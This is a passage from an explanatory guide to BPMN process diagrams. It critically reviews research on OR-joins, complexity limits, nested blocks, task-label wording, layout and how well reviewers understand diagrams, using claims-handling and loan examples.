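| Optional tasks | OR pair | AND pair, with an XOR pair around each task to allow skipping it | XOR pair, with one branch for every combination |
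|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 56 |

With four tasks, only the last version exceeds the 50-element limit, and its XOR-split has 15 branches. The AND version grows slowly as tasks are added, but it lets the company skip every task. If the company must do at least one, somebody has to state that rule in words, and a reader who studies only the connectors will miss it.

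With two optional tasks, drawing the combinations separately is defensible. With three or more, a small OR block is probably easier to review than either alternative, though no experiment cited here has compared them. If software will run the diagram automatically, the modeler should test the block in that software first.

An OR-join outside such a block is a better candidate for removal. Favre and Völzer show when a modeler can replace one without changing the rest of a loop-free diagram. If every incoming arc always receives a token, an AND-join can replace it, and if exactly one always does, an XOR-join can. Otherwise, the modeler tries to group the incoming arcs so that every run uses exactly one arc from each group. An XOR-join then merges each group, and an AND-join waits for all the groups. An arc that belongs to several groups needs an AND-split. The complaint procedure allowed this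 kind of replacement, with the two follow-up paths as one group and archiving as the other.

The loan diagram doesn't allow it. Every run that reaches OR1 uses the arc from the contract, and only some also use the arc from the analysis. If the analysis arc had a group to itself, that group would be empty for existing clients. If it shared a group with the contract arc, new clients would use both. The modeler therefore has to change something earlier in the diagram, as in this version:

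```
AND1 -> set up contract -> AND2 -> sign contract
                           AND2 -> AND3
AND1 -> XOR4 -> analyze requirements -> XOR5 -> AND3 -> offer further products
        XOR4 -> XOR5
```

The bank now always starts two branches, and the analysis branch includes a path that skips the analysis. AND3 waits for both branches. This removes the OR-join without changing the number of elements. The only change in behavior is that the bank may now decide whether to do the analysis after it has started on the contract. This makes no practical difference, because a client is either new or not from the beginning.

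Favre and Völzer prove, however, that in some diagrams, even simple ones without loops, no combination of AND and XOR connectors can reproduce an OR-join's waiting behavior unless the modeler also restructures the rest of the diagram. The modeler could write out every possible course of the process as a separate path, but the diagram might then become exponentially larger.

### Numerical limits for connectors

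In *Towards Thresholds of Control Flow Complexity Measures for BPMN models*, Sánchez-González, Ruiz and colleagues derived limits for control-flow complexity, the metric that scores each split by its type and number of branches. They based these limits on three experiments at a Spanish university, with 22, 40 and 9 students. The experiments used 15 BPMN diagrams with total complexities from 0 to 33. Students answered questions about the diagrams and rated how difficult each was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult).

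The researchers based their limits on the ratings, not on the answers. They counted a diagram as hard to understand if its rating was above the median, and used logistic regression to estimate how likely that was at each level of complexity. The table gives the limits averaged over the three experiments. The probabilities follow from the published coefficients, and the last two columns express the limits as numbers of two-branch splits.

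| Level | Probability of a high difficulty rating | XOR value | OR value | AND value | Two-way XOR-splits | Two-way OR-splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 20% | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Easy | 30% | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Moderate | 50% | 22 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Difficult | 70% | 31 | 9 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Very difficult | 90% | 46 | 14 | 7 | 23 | 4 |

The conversion matters because Sánchez-González and colleagues, in their abstract, treat the values as numbers of connectors and say that a very easy diagram may have six XORs and one OR. A value of 6 allows only three two-way XOR-splits. Even the smallest OR-split adds 3, so a very easy or easy diagram can't contain any OR-splits.

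The limits at the bottom of the table go beyond the data. No diagram in the experiments had an XOR value over 25, an OR value over 9 or more than three AND-splits. Only three diagrams had any AND-splits, and these were among the four most complex, which may be why the limit for AND looks so strict. That strict limit doesn't fit Figl and Laue's finding that readers handle concurrency fairly well.

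Complexity was also only loosely related to difficulty. Three diagrams with complexities of 0 or 2 received the lowest difficulty rating, 1. But another diagram with a complexity of 2 received a 3, as did one with a complexity of 31, and diagrams with complexities of 8 and 33 both received a 4.

The ratings may be misleading. The 40 undergraduates in one experiment found the diagrams easier than the other two groups did, but they were the least efficient at answering questions about them. Sánchez-González and colleagues suspect these students overestimated their ability. The students' ratings raised the average limits. The XOR value with a 50% probability was about 27 for them and 18 to 19 for the other groups.

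The metric also ignores joins. The loan diagram's OR value is 0, although its OR-join is the connector that makes readers look back the most. The limits are therefore useful at most as a reason to look again at a diagram with, say, more than ten XOR-splits, not as a reason to approve one with fewer.

### What the alternatives cost

Changing a diagram's connectors usually adds elements. The following table shows how each common change affects the number of elements, where a positive number means a larger diagram.

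| Change | Elements added |
|---|---|
| Divide a connector of degree d until each part has degree 3 | d − 3 |
| Replace an OR-join by sorting its arcs into groups (each arc in one group) | 1 for each group with more than one arc |
| Replace an OR pair around k optional tasks by an AND pair with skips | 2k |
| Move the loop in the claims diagram to a repeating subdiagram | 3 in total, but −3 in the main diagram |
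| Write out the same loop for at most k requests for papers | 3k − 2 |

A connector is worth dividing when it both joins and splits paths, as the connector with six arcs in the complaint procedure did. Dividing it fully would have added three connectors, but the redrawn version added only two, which left one connector with four arcs.

A single choice with many outcomes, however, seems better left at one connector. Suppose the delivery company sends a claim to one of five country offices. One XOR-split with five branches has degree six, and a reader can see at a glance that only one office gets the claim. Four two-way splits would lower the degree to three, but they would replace one question with a series of questions and raise control-flow complexity from 5 to 8. If each split had its own join, the offices would also be farther apart in Figl and Laue's sense. Degree and control-flow complexity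 therefore favor different designs, and the correlation from twelve diagrams is too weak to decide between them.

Loops are harder to avoid, because much real work repeats. BPMN lets a modeler mark a subdiagram as repeating, so one task, "complete the papers", could replace the four elements of the loop in the claims diagram. The main diagram would shrink from 16 elements to 13 and run from left to right, but a reviewer would have to open the subdiagram to see the request.

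Writing the loop out keeps everything on one page. If the company allows one request, the diagram shows a check, a request, a second check and then the decision, which adds one element. A reader can see, without imagining a second pass, that a claim may go through both the request and the parcel inspection. Allowing three requests adds seven elements, and the join after the checks then has five arcs. Writing the loop out also changes the process, since the company must now decide after the last check even if papers are still missing. That is an advantage if the business wants a limit anyway. If it doesn't, the modeler can keep the loop and write next to the choice inside it that both branches may run for the same claim.

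## Nesting branches in matched blocks

A connector is easier to understand when its partner is close by and nothing else joins or leaves in between. Guideline 4 therefore asks for a matching join of the same type for every split, with blocks placed side by side or one inside another. Mendling and colleagues compare such a diagram to a formula with balanced brackets. With round brackets for an AND pair, square brackets for an XOR pair and braces for a loop, the claims diagram becomes:

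```
A { B C } ( D E ) [ F G ] H
```

Brackets can be mismatched, or their pairs can overlap. In `[ F G )`, an AND-join closes an XOR-split, which causes the deadlock described earlier. In `( D [ E ) F ]`, every bracket has a match, but the pairs overlap. An overlap in a diagram isn't necessarily a formal error, but readers can't understand any part of it on its own.

### Untangling a crossing

Suppose the delivery company refuses some claims immediately and asks an expert about the doubtful ones before paying or refusing them. As before, a connector listed more than once is the same connector each time.

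```
Crossing
XOR1 -> ask expert -> XOR2 -> pay -> XOR4
                      XOR2 -> XOR3 -> refuse -> XOR4
XOR1 -> XOR3

Nested
XOR1 -> ask expert -> XOR2 -> pay -> XOR3 -> XOR4
                      XOR2 -> refuse -> XOR3
XOR1 -> refuse -> XOR4
```

In the crossing version, an arc from XOR1 enters the middle of the choice that starts at XOR2. The nested version removes this arc by drawing the refusal twice, so it has eight elements instead of seven. A modeler can get from one to the other as follows:

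1. Start with an innermost split, here XOR2.
2. Follow its branches to the first connector where they all meet, here XOR4.
3. Compare the two types. If they differ, ask what the business intended before redrawing anything, because this may be a formal error.
4. Look for other arcs that enter or leave between the split and the join. If there are none, treat the block as a single task and move on to the next split outward.
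5. If an arc enters at an XOR-join, give each incoming path its own copy of whatever follows, up to the point where the surrounding paths come together.
6. If a join now closes two blocks at once, add a connector so that each block has its own.

Step 5 can require a lot of copying. If refusing a claim took four tasks instead of one, the modeler would have to copy all four. *Understanding Business Process Models* (Dumas, La Rosa and colleagues, 2012) points out that some duplication is unavoidable with any method, as research on compilers had already shown. The study ran BPStruct, a program that nests a diagram as far as possible, on 59 unnested diagrams from IBM's consulting practice. The average size rose from 25 elements to 38, with about 50% more tasks and nearly 50% more connectors. In an earlier study of SAP diagrams, nesting increased the size by only 22% on average and 63% at most.

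The nested IBM diagrams were also less dense, which Dumas and colleagues take as a sign of less clutter. But density falls whenever a diagram grows, and the number of arcs per element hardly changed (1.19 before nesting and 1.18 after).

### Fragments that cannot be nested

Some fragments have no nested equivalent, however many tasks the modeler copies. One cause is a dependency that crosses between parallel branches. Suppose the company can repack a parcel as soon as the inspection is done, but can decide the claim only after both the inspection and the policy check.

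```
AND1 -> inspect parcel -> AND2 -> repack parcel -> AND4
AND1 -> check policy -> AND3 -> decide claim -> AND4
AND2 -> AND3
```

A modeler could put the inspection and the policy check in one block, and repacking and the decision in a second block after it, but then repacking would have to wait for the policy check. Alternatively, the inspection and repacking could form one branch, parallel to the policy check, with the decision after both, but then the decision would have to wait for repacking. In the original, an employee can start repacking before the policy check is finished and still be repacking when a colleague decides the claim. Neither nested version allows this, so a model that offers a choice between them doesn't allow it either.

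This pattern is probably common in AI agents' task graphs that show only dependencies. Those graphs cannot deadlock, so forcing them into matched blocks would add waiting time without making their logic safer.

The other cause is a loop with more than one exit. In the bank's loan diagram, a request can leave the loop after the risk assessment or after the client check. To nest this loop, the bank would have to record why the request is leaving, send every request out through the same exit, and test the recorded value afterwards. Dumas and colleagues consider this undesirable in a process diagram, and the reader would have to keep track of a value as well as the paths. Of their 59 diagrams, 11 could not be fully nested, all because of such loops.

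### Nesting and formal errors

Like the 2007 error study, Ralf Laue and Jan Mendling's results support structuredness as a way to avoid formal errors. They studied the SAP collection with two measures, the degree of structuredness and the number of unmatched connectors. Several of the other error studies used the same collection, so these results add little independent confirmation.

Low structuredness is less impressive as a warning sign. Houy, Fettke and Loos (2016), in *Towards the Development of Stylized Facts*, quote the results of applying the 0.79 threshold to the 429 diagrams that Mendling and colleagues used for validation. The threshold flagged about 30% of the faulty diagrams, and only about a quarter of the diagrams it flagged were faulty. Its reported accuracy was over 90%, but always guessing "no error" would have been right more often, because the threshold gave about three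 false alarms for every correct warning.

Unnested diagrams can also be correct. Of the 533 diagrams without formal errors in the IBM collection, 59 were unnested. Dumas and colleagues note that the earlier studies compared nested diagrams of some processes with unnested diagrams of others. A difficult process may lead people to draw tangled diagrams, and it may lead to errors however they draw it.

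Avoiding formal errors is a weak reason to nest the branches of a finished diagram. If checking software finds no errors, redrawing the diagram with the same behavior can't remove any. Mendling and colleagues expect a nested diagram to be safer to change later, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### The study behind the readability claim

Guideline 4 also states that unstructured diagrams are harder to understand, and cites the experiment with 73 students. Yet in that experiment, structuredness did not correlate with comprehension in the expected direction. The experiment's twelve diagrams are too few to show that nesting is harmful, but the results can't support the guideline either. In a 2008 experiment with 42 participants, Mendling and Strembeck found zero correlation between structuredness and the share of correct answers.

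The claim nevertheless looks well supported in the literature. Houy and colleagues collected statements from 101 publications and concluded that more structured diagrams are easier to understand. For their main statement, they list 25 supporting passages from 18 studies and grade each passage by its kind of evidence.

| Basis of the passage | Passages |
|---|---|
| Argument, with or without references | 21 |
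| Interviews with experts | 1 |
| Formal errors in diagrams | 2 |
| Experiment with readers | 1 |

Some of the arguments shouldn't count as support, including guideline 4 itself and the hypotheses stated before the experiments with 73 and 42 people. Houy and colleagues list the zero correlation as the only contrary finding. They also count two background sentences from Dumas and colleagues in favor of structuredness but leave out the result of the Dumas experiment, which showed no overall benefit.

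### The same processes drawn both ways

That experiment is the most direct test, because it compared nested and unnested versions of the same process. The readers were students in their tenth week of process modeling courses in Brisbane. Dumas and colleagues analyzed the answers of 55 of the 110 participants, after excluding those with a lot of modeling experience and some implausible responses. Each student read eight BPMN diagrams on paper, four nested and four not, and never saw both versions of one process. The tasks in the diagrams had letters instead of names, and students were asked six questions about each diagram.

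In the table, the arrows lead from the unnested version to the nested one.

| Diagram | Elements | Connectors | Correct, unnested | Correct, nested | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 → 30 | 7 → 5 | 4.26 | 4.29 | No |
| 2 | 16 → 24 | 6 → 5 | 4.64 | 4.85 | No |
| 3 | 16 → 21 | 6 → 8 | 3.85 | 3.32 | Yes |
| 4 | 20 → 33 | 7 → 14 | 4.46 | 5.07 | Yes |
| 5 | 26 → 32 | 8 → 10 | 4.70 | 4.43 | Yes |
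| 6 | 24 → 27 | 9 → 8 | 4.32 | 4.89 | Yes |
| 7 | 18 → 21 | 7 → 8 | 4.56 | 4.18 | No |
| 8 | 24 → 25 | 8 → 7 | 3.57 | 4.30 | No |

Nesting significantly raised scores for two diagrams and significantly lowered them for two others. Copying tasks did not seem to matter much, since the three diagrams that grew most (1, 2 and 4) all scored higher when nested. Diagram 4 grew from 13 tasks to 19.

Whether nesting helped seemed to depend mainly on how it changed the number of connectors. Readers did better with the nested version in all four cases where it had fewer connectors, and worse in three of the four where it had more. The exception was diagram 4, where the number of connectors doubled and readers still did better. Dumas and colleagues suggest that nesting helps if it doesn't add connectors, though they acknowledge that eight diagrams are too few to establish this. They also looked at size,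 density and two other metrics, which makes it more likely that some metric would match the results by chance.

A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that one group of students was better at the task. The first group read the nested versions of the odd-numbered diagrams and the unnested versions of the even-numbered ones, and the second group did the reverse. The second group averaged 4.56 correct answers, compared with 4.15 for the first, and scored higher on every diagram except diagram 1, where the two were almost level. A stronger second group would make nesting appear to help with even-numbered diagrams and hurt with odd-numbered ones, which is what happened from diagram 2 onward. The analysis adjusted for the students' knowledge of modeling theory, but the adjusted scores show the same alternation.

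Correcting each comparison for the average gap between the groups leaves differences of −0.20 to +0.44 correct answers, with six of the eight in favor of nesting. The average advantage of nesting is then 0.18 where it didn't add connectors and 0.06 where it did, so little of the connector pattern remains. The correction is rough, and the gap between the groups may not explain everything. Results were reportedly similar in a separate experiment where one group saw only nested diagrams and another only unnested ones, and a difference between groups would not produce an alternating pattern there.

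The overall averages are more reliable, because both groups contributed equally to each. Readers answered an average of 4.42 of the six questions correctly with nested diagrams and 4.30 with unnested ones. Nesting seems to make little difference on average for novices reading diagrams of this size.

### How deep the blocks can go

A perfectly structured diagram can still have many levels of nested blocks. For example, a structured diagram of the choice between five country offices has one level of blocks if it uses a single XOR-split, but four if it uses two-way choices, each inside a branch of the one before.

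Figl and Laue's distance between two tasks captures part of this. It comes from a tree with the whole diagram at the top and each block below the one that contains it. A modeler can calculate it by finding the smallest part of the diagram that contains both tasks, counting how many blocks inside that part enclose each task, and adding one to the sum of the two counts. The first and last of the five offices are 1 apart with a single split and 4 apart with the two-way choices.

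The next table groups Figl and Laue's 64 questions by distance. The difficulty ratings again run from 1 to 7.

| Distance | Questions | Correct answers | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 80% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 13 | 80% | 3.30 |
| 3 | 15 | 77% | 3.42 |
| 4 to 7 | 17 | 72% | about 3.5 |

Participants found questions harder as soon as the tasks were in different blocks, while accuracy fell only at greater distances, and by less. The correlation with distance had a magnitude of 0.37 for correct answers and 0.61 for perceived difficulty. Figl and Laue advise against deep nesting, but they consider their data on distances above 3 too limited to be reliable.

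Nobody has established how many levels of nesting readers can follow. The experiment with 73 students and its later analysis found no significant relation between a diagram's nesting level and its score. This is compatible with Figl and Laue's result, because a deep block makes a question harder only if the question is about something inside it. Moreno-Montes de Oca and colleagues, whom Houy and colleagues quote, list both "model as structured as possible" and a warning against deeply nested blocks, but they don't say how many levels are too many.

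Distance also isn't enough to decide whether to nest a diagram, because a tangled part counts as a single region in the tree. Two tasks inside it can be only 1 apart even if the paths between them are hard to follow.

### When to restructure

When drawing a new diagram, a modeler should close each split with its own join by default. This takes little effort at that stage and rules out the most common deadlocks. Restructuring a finished diagram takes more work, because somebody has to redraw it, check that its behavior is unchanged and explain the new version to people who knew the old one.

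If checking software finds a fault in a tangled part, that part is worth rebuilding as blocks. If it finds none, the modeler can sketch the nested version, and redrawing is reasonable if that version adds no connectors, copies only one or two tasks and leaves no task more than two blocks deep. The expert fragment qualifies, since it gains one task and no connectors. These limits are a cautious reading of little evidence, and a modeler who wants to exceed them should first test both versions by asking a few colleagues about the rules that matter.

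Otherwise the diagram is better left alone, especially when parallel branches cross because the work itself overlaps, or when a loop has several exits. A short note beside the crossing, such as "the decision waits for the inspection and the policy check, but not for repacking", helps a reviewer more than a tidier diagram of a slightly different process.

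## Wording labels and arranging the layout

Two people can agree about every connector in a diagram and still disagree about the process because they interpret a task's name differently. Connectors have fixed definitions, but labels are ordinary language, and modelers can word them largely as they please. They have the same freedom with layout, since moving a symbol doesn't change what the process allows.

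### Three styles of label

In *The Impact of Activity Labeling Styles on Process Model Quality*, Mendling and Reijers (2008) examined the task labels in the SAP collection and found three styles. The table gives two examples of each style, one from the Dutch complaint procedure and one from SAP.

| Style | How the label names the action | Complaint procedure | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-object | With a verb at the start | Inform complainant | Release purchase requisition |
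| Action-noun | With a noun made from a verb | Complaint analysis | Invoice verification |
| Rest | Not at all | Incident agenda | Warehouse |

The seven guidelines recommend the verb-object style. In *On Labeling Quality in Business Process Models* (2009), Leopold, Smirnov and Mendling found that about a third of the SAP labels use another style. They also count a lone verb such as "process" as verb-object, so a label they classify as verb-object can still lack an object.

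"Printing notification" is an action-noun label that could mean printing a notification or notifying somebody who will do the printing. Verb-object labels can be ambiguous too, because many English words are both verbs and nouns. "Measure processing" could mean measuring how the processing goes or processing a measure. *Recognising Activity Labeling Styles in Business Process Models* (Leopold, Smirnov and Mendling, 2011) gives the example "Plan integration", which could mean planning an integration or integrating a plan. "Incident agenda" has no verb, so the reader has to guess one. Staff at the agency know that they put the referral on the agenda, but an outsider might think they consult the agenda.

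Label styles can be hard to tell apart, even in the research literature. Dikici and colleagues give "export license check" as an example of the verb-object style, which would mean that the clerk exports a license check. In a trading company, the clerk more likely checks an export license, which would make the label an example of the action-noun style.

In the SAP collection, researchers judged 5.1% of the verb-object labels and 9% of the action-noun labels to be ambiguous, which gives the verb-object style a modest advantage. They counted every label in the rest category as ambiguous because none of them names an action, so that figure doesn't measure how often readers misunderstand such labels.

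Leopold and colleagues also found that their software, which often failed to recognize the verbs in short labels, did considerably better when they put the words "You have to" in front of each one. A modeler can check labels the same way. "You have to inform complainant" is almost a sentence, but the prefix doesn't fit "complaint analysis". A modeler who wanted somebody to process a measure will notice that "You have to measure processing" gives the wrong instruction.

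Modeling tools can now check label style automatically. SAP's *Action Noun Classification in Modeling Rule 3.1* describes a check in the Signavio modeling software that compares task labels with fixed word patterns. It classifies any label that matches a pattern as action-noun, even if the label appears to contain a verb. Such a check covers only a label's form, and a label with the right form can still mislead.

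### What 29 students thought of the styles

The guideline is based on an experiment in *Activity labeling in process modeling* (2010), by Jan Mendling, Hajo Reijers and Jan Recker. They showed 29 postgraduate students in Eindhoven a process diagram and asked them to rate how ambiguous and how useful its labels were. The students rated verb-object labels the least ambiguous and the most useful, and labels in the rest category worst on both. Mendling and colleagues call the advantage of the verb-object style significant, and Dikici and colleagues report that the students' familiarity with the subject matter did not significantly change the effect.

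The students gave their opinions of the labels but did not have to say what a clerk would do at each task, so the experiment did not count comprehension errors. A student may call "Incident agenda" ambiguous and still guess its meaning correctly from the tasks around it. Worse, a reader may see only one meaning of an ambiguous label, find it clear, and be wrong. Ratings can't detect that kind of mistake, and a reviewer is least likely to ask about it because the label seems clear.

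The guideline is still worth following, mainly because it has so few drawbacks. Rewording a label adds no elements and can't cause a deadlock. A modeler who has to supply a verb and an object must also at least decide what the task is.

### Letters in place of names

Two sets of experiments have compared process diagrams whose tasks have ordinary names with the same diagrams using single letters, and neither found that names helped people understand the process. Leopold and colleagues cite dual coding theory, which holds that people take in information more easily when it comes as both words and pictures. That would suggest that diagrams without meaningful labels are harder to read.

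In 2008, Jan Mendling and Mark Strembeck tested 42 students and practitioners on six processes. As Melcher and Seese describe it, each participant was randomly given a questionnaire whose labels were either letters or text, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each process, for up to 36 points. Total scores did not differ significantly between the two versions, but longer labels correlated strongly with fewer correct answers.

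With only 42 people divided between two versions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The correlation with length is also uncertain, since it rests on only six processes, which differed in structure as well as wording. Melcher and Seese object that the experimenters changed several factors at once. They also point out that the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose their few questions.

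Mendling, Strembeck and Recker followed this up with a four-part series of experiments with 119 participants. This time, readers were clearly more accurate and efficient at answering questions when the diagrams had no text labels.

The researchers attribute this to cognitive load. The questions were about control flow, such as whether two tasks can run at the same time, and could be answered from the arcs and connectors alone. When tasks are labeled with letters, a reader finds the two tasks and follows the arcs. When they are labeled with names, the reader also has to read each label, remember it and pick it out from others that may look similar, which doesn't help answer the question.

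Names also let readers guess from what they know of the business, which worried Figl and Laue in their experiment. Some of those guesses will be wrong, and the correct ones evidently didn't make up for the extra reading.

A diagram that somebody has to approve still needs descriptive labels. If the tasks were only letters, a reviewer could work out that F comes before E but couldn't object that the company was paying for a parcel before checking the policy. The result matters more for interpreting other experiments. The 73 students in the twelve-diagram experiment and the readers of nested and unnested diagrams in Brisbane all saw letters, so people reading real diagrams probably make more control-flow mistakes than those scores suggest.

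It is also a reason to keep labels short. Leopold and colleagues recommend at least two words, enough for an action and an object, and at most eight. The upper limit comes from Flesch's work on prose, which rated sentences of up to eight words as very easy to understand and sentences of 14 words as still fairly easy. Because that work measured sentences rather than labels, and a diagram may contain dozens of labels, eight words is better treated as a maximum than as a target. The claims diagram needs only two or three words per task.

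### Direction of flow

The BPMN standard advises modelers to run the main flow from left to right or from top to bottom, and to draw messages between participants at right angles to it. Figl and Strembeck (2014) point out in *On the Importance of Flow Direction in Business Process Models* that most recommendations about direction lack empirical evidence.

Older experiments with other kinds of diagrams support using the usual direction. In one on flowcharts, people made the fewest errors and took the least time when the chart ran from left to right. Top to bottom came second and right to left last. But people can get used to an unusual layout. In an eye-tracking study by Winn, readers of reversed diagrams did worse at first, but after four trials they had stopped looking for information in the upper left corner.

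In *Findings from an Experiment on Flow Direction of Business Process Models*, Figl and Strembeck gave 44 students two BPMN diagrams, each running left to right, right to left, top to bottom or bottom to top, and asked eight questions about each diagram. The diagrams were labeled with letters for half of the students and with names for the other half. Figl and Strembeck expected left to right to work best, but the results were less clear-cut, and the students coped well with the uncommon directions.

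This was a pilot with about 11 participants for each direction. By the paper's own calculation, a proper test would need about 270 participants. *Investigating the Flow Direction in Business Process Models*, a thesis from Ulm that used eye tracking with 28 participants, also tested all four directions and found no significant differences. Two small experiments can't rule out a moderate disadvantage for unusual directions, though a drastic one would probably have been visible. Left to right remains the sensible default for readers of English because they expect it and it takes no extra work.

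Keeping to one direction may matter more than which direction it is. *Detection and Quantification of Flow Consistency in Business Process Models* (Bernstein, Neurauter and colleagues, 2016) shows how to measure this consistency, but treats its effect on understanding as still needing systematic study. One argument for consistency is that it makes loops easier to spot. A loop has to return to where it started, so at least one of its arcs must run against the main direction. In the claims diagram, only the path through "request missing papers" runs backward, so a reader can spot the loop at a glance. This is useful because readers so often overlook loops. If the modeler had also drawn some ordinary arcs from right to left to save space, a backward arc would no longer indicate a loop.

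### Crossing lines and distant joins

Figl and Strembeck include having few crossing lines among the layout principles for graphs in general. For process diagrams, Dikici and colleagues summarize UML experiments with 78 readers. Readers of diagrams that followed a set of layout rules were more accurate and efficient than readers of diagrams that broke them. This is good evidence that layout matters, but the bad diagrams each broke several rules, so the results don't show how much harm crossing lines do on their own.

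Crossing lines are different from overlapping blocks. The fragment in which the company repacks a parcel while a colleague decides the claim can't be nested, but the modeler can draw it without crossings by putting the inspection branch above the policy branch and drawing the connecting arc straight down from AND2 to AND3. A perfectly nested diagram can still be full of crossings if the modeler places its symbols carelessly. Moving symbols to remove a crossing is always worth trying, since it neither copies tasks nor changes the order of the work.

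Modelers have only convention to guide how far apart on the page to place a split and its join. Figl and Laue measure distance in blocks, not centimeters, so their results don't show that spreading a block out makes it harder to read. It is still reasonable to keep the two connectors close enough to see together and to put them on the same line, with the branches above and below, as the claims diagram does with AND1 and AND2. A reader who reaches the join can then look straight back to see what kind of split opened the block.

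### Coloring matching connectors

When a block is too long for that, color can show that its two ends belong together. Dikici and colleagues summarize an experiment with 103 participants that used colors to highlight matching connectors. Novices answered more questions correctly with the colors, but the colors had no significant effect on efficiency.

The researchers expected color to help because it shows readers which parts of the diagram form a unit, and because people process color faster than shapes. The results fit the first reason better, since faster processing should also have raised efficiency.

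Coloring a split and its join alike shows which two symbols belong together, so the reader doesn't have to trace the arcs to find out. Hannebauer, Hesenius and Gruhn (2018), in *Does syntax highlighting help programming novices?*, found that syntax highlighting did not help novices understand source code. That result may not carry over to splits and joins, because syntax highlighting marks what kind of word something is, which the reader can already see.

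Color helps only where there are pairs to mark, so the most tangled diagrams would get the least help. In the bank's loan diagram, for example, none of the eight connectors has a proper partner. A matching color also doesn't mean that the connectors are of the right type. If somebody changed AND1 and AND2 to XOR, they would still be a pair and have the same color. Numbering the pairs as well makes the diagram usable for color-blind readers and on black-and-white printouts.

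### Five labels rewritten

Suppose the delivery company's staff had drawn their own version of the claims process, and it contained the labels in the left column.

| Original label | Problem | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | No action | Store damaged parcel |
| Refund notification | Tell the customer about the refund, or tell accounts to pay it? | Tell customer about refund |
| Review request | Review a request, or request a review? | Ask supervisor to review claim |
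| Check customer's papers and request missing ones if necessary | Two tasks and a choice in one label | Check papers; Request missing papers |
| Update customer record | Hides what the task changes | Block customer from further claims |

Only the staff can supply most of these answers. If a modeler rewrites "Refund notification" without asking them, the new label is as likely to be false as true. A false label is worse than the vague one, which a reviewer might have questioned.

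"Review request" looks like a correct verb-object label, so a style checker should accept it. But it could mean either "review the request" or "request for review", and both are plausible in a claims department. The clerk might deal with a customer's request, or pass the claim to someone else and have to wait.

The fourth label has nine words, one more than the suggested limit, but the main problem is that "if necessary" describes a choice that belongs in the diagram. Rewriting the label means adding an XOR-split after the check, and a loop if the company also checks the new papers. This makes the diagram larger, but software can check a path that was previously hidden in the text.

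"Update customer record" is the most dangerous of the five. In this company, the task marks the customer as a suspected fraudster, and the website then rejects any further claims from that person. But the label is short, has a verb and an object, and passes the "You have to" test, so most reviewers would imagine a clerk correcting an address and move on. Verbs such as "update", "process" and "handle" fit almost any task, so when a label uses one, the modeler should ask what the task changes, and for whom. If the staff answer that they sometimes correct an address and sometimes block the customer, the diagram needs two tasks and a choice between them.

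## Choosing reviewers and checking that they understand

One person may understand the same diagram much better than another. A company that wants a process checked may therefore gain as much from choosing the right reviewer as from redrawing the diagram. It also needs a way to check whether the reviewer has understood it.

### How much depends on the reader

The 73 students in the experiment all received the same twelve diagrams of 25 tasks, so the results allow a rough comparison between the influence of readers and diagrams. Reader characteristics explained 15.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 6.1% for diagram characteristics.

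The diagrams would probably have explained more of the variation if some had had 10 tasks and others 80, but they all had the same number, and eleven of the twelve did not differ significantly in their scores. The readers also varied less than a company's staff would, since all of them came from process modeling courses. The percentages therefore support only the claim that the reader matters at least as much as the diagram when size is fixed. At least 78% of the variation remains unexplained. Some of that is probably due to things nobody recorded, such as how carefully each student worked, and some to luck with particular questions.

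The students from Eindhoven did best. Their training included formal analysis, working out from the exact rules of a notation what a process can and cannot do. Most of the questions required this, so the training probably helped. But the students at the three universities may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in the subject.

Eight professionals did worse than the students, averaging 5.83 points out of 9 compared with 6.92. This is weak evidence about professionals in general, because two scores of about 2.6 could produce the whole gap even if the other six professionals matched the student average. The tasks in the diagrams also had letters instead of names, so the professionals couldn't use their knowledge of how businesses work, which is a large part of what they would bring to a real review. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that years of working with process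 diagrams make someone able to read one accurately.

In 2019, Jan Mendling, Jan Recker, Hajo Reijers and Henrik Leopold reviewed the reader characteristics recorded in earlier experiments, and found the choice so unsystematic that the results were hard to compare. They then tested how such characteristics related to comprehension by having more than 500 students and practitioners answer questions about BPMN diagrams. They found that what people call experience covers several different things, which were related to comprehension in different ways. A job title or a number of years is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reviewer. Asking what the person has been trained to do with diagrams is more informative, and testing the person is better still.

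### Why reviewers can't vouch for themselves

Reviewers' own reports of whether they know the notation and found the diagram clear may be a poor guide to how well they understand it, though they are much easier to collect than test scores. In the experiment with 73 students, self-rated knowledge of process modeling did not predict scores. Perceived difficulty correlated with scores, but only at 0.234, so the two shared about 5% of their variation.

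One possible reason is that people who misread a diagram often don't realize it. A reader who overlooks the loop in the claims diagram sees a simple choice between requesting papers and inspecting the parcel, and may rate the diagram as easier than a reader who notices the loop and has to think about a second pass.

Reviewers can also overestimate how well they understand the notation. In the inspection study described below, participants rated their confidence in understanding BPMN at a median of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reported 44 false positives because they had misunderstood the rules of BPMN.

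### Finding what is wrong with a diagram

Most comprehension tests measure only part of what a reviewer does. In the experiment with 73 students, eight of the nine points were for questions about the relations between tasks, and one was for a question about possible errors. A person can correctly answer that the diagram allows the company to pay before checking the policy, but not object to that order because the test didn't ask whether it was right.

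Haisjackl, Soffer and colleagues (2016), in *How do humans inspect BPMN models*, studied the other part. They asked twelve people to think aloud while finding as many problems as they could in two BPMN diagrams on paper. Six were students, four academics and two professionals, and all had at least two years of modeling experience. The smaller diagram showed how a company sells custom-mixed muesli, and had 13 tasks and 14 problems planted by the researchers. The larger one showed the development of a new product, and had 45 tasks and 25 planted problems.

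The participants found 40% of the problems in the smaller diagram (67 of 168 chances, although the paper reports 41.67%) and 66% of those in the larger one. The two diagrams contained different problems, so this doesn't mean that large diagrams are easier to review. The next table shows how often participants found the main kinds of problem across both diagrams.

| Planted problem | Number planted | Found |
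|---|---|---|
| Obviously misplaced task, such as "go for a smoke" | 3 | 92% |
| Wrong use of AND or XOR connectors, including deadlocks | 10 | 88% |
| Paths that split or join at a task, with no connector | 2 | 75% |
| Unclear or badly worded label | 5 | 63% |
| Less obviously misplaced task, such as "check stock market news" | 2 | 63% |
| Flow from right to left | 3 | 39% |
| Customer may have to pay twice; department names swapped | 2 | 29% |
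| Wrong use of a connector that waits for the first of several events | 2 | 25% |
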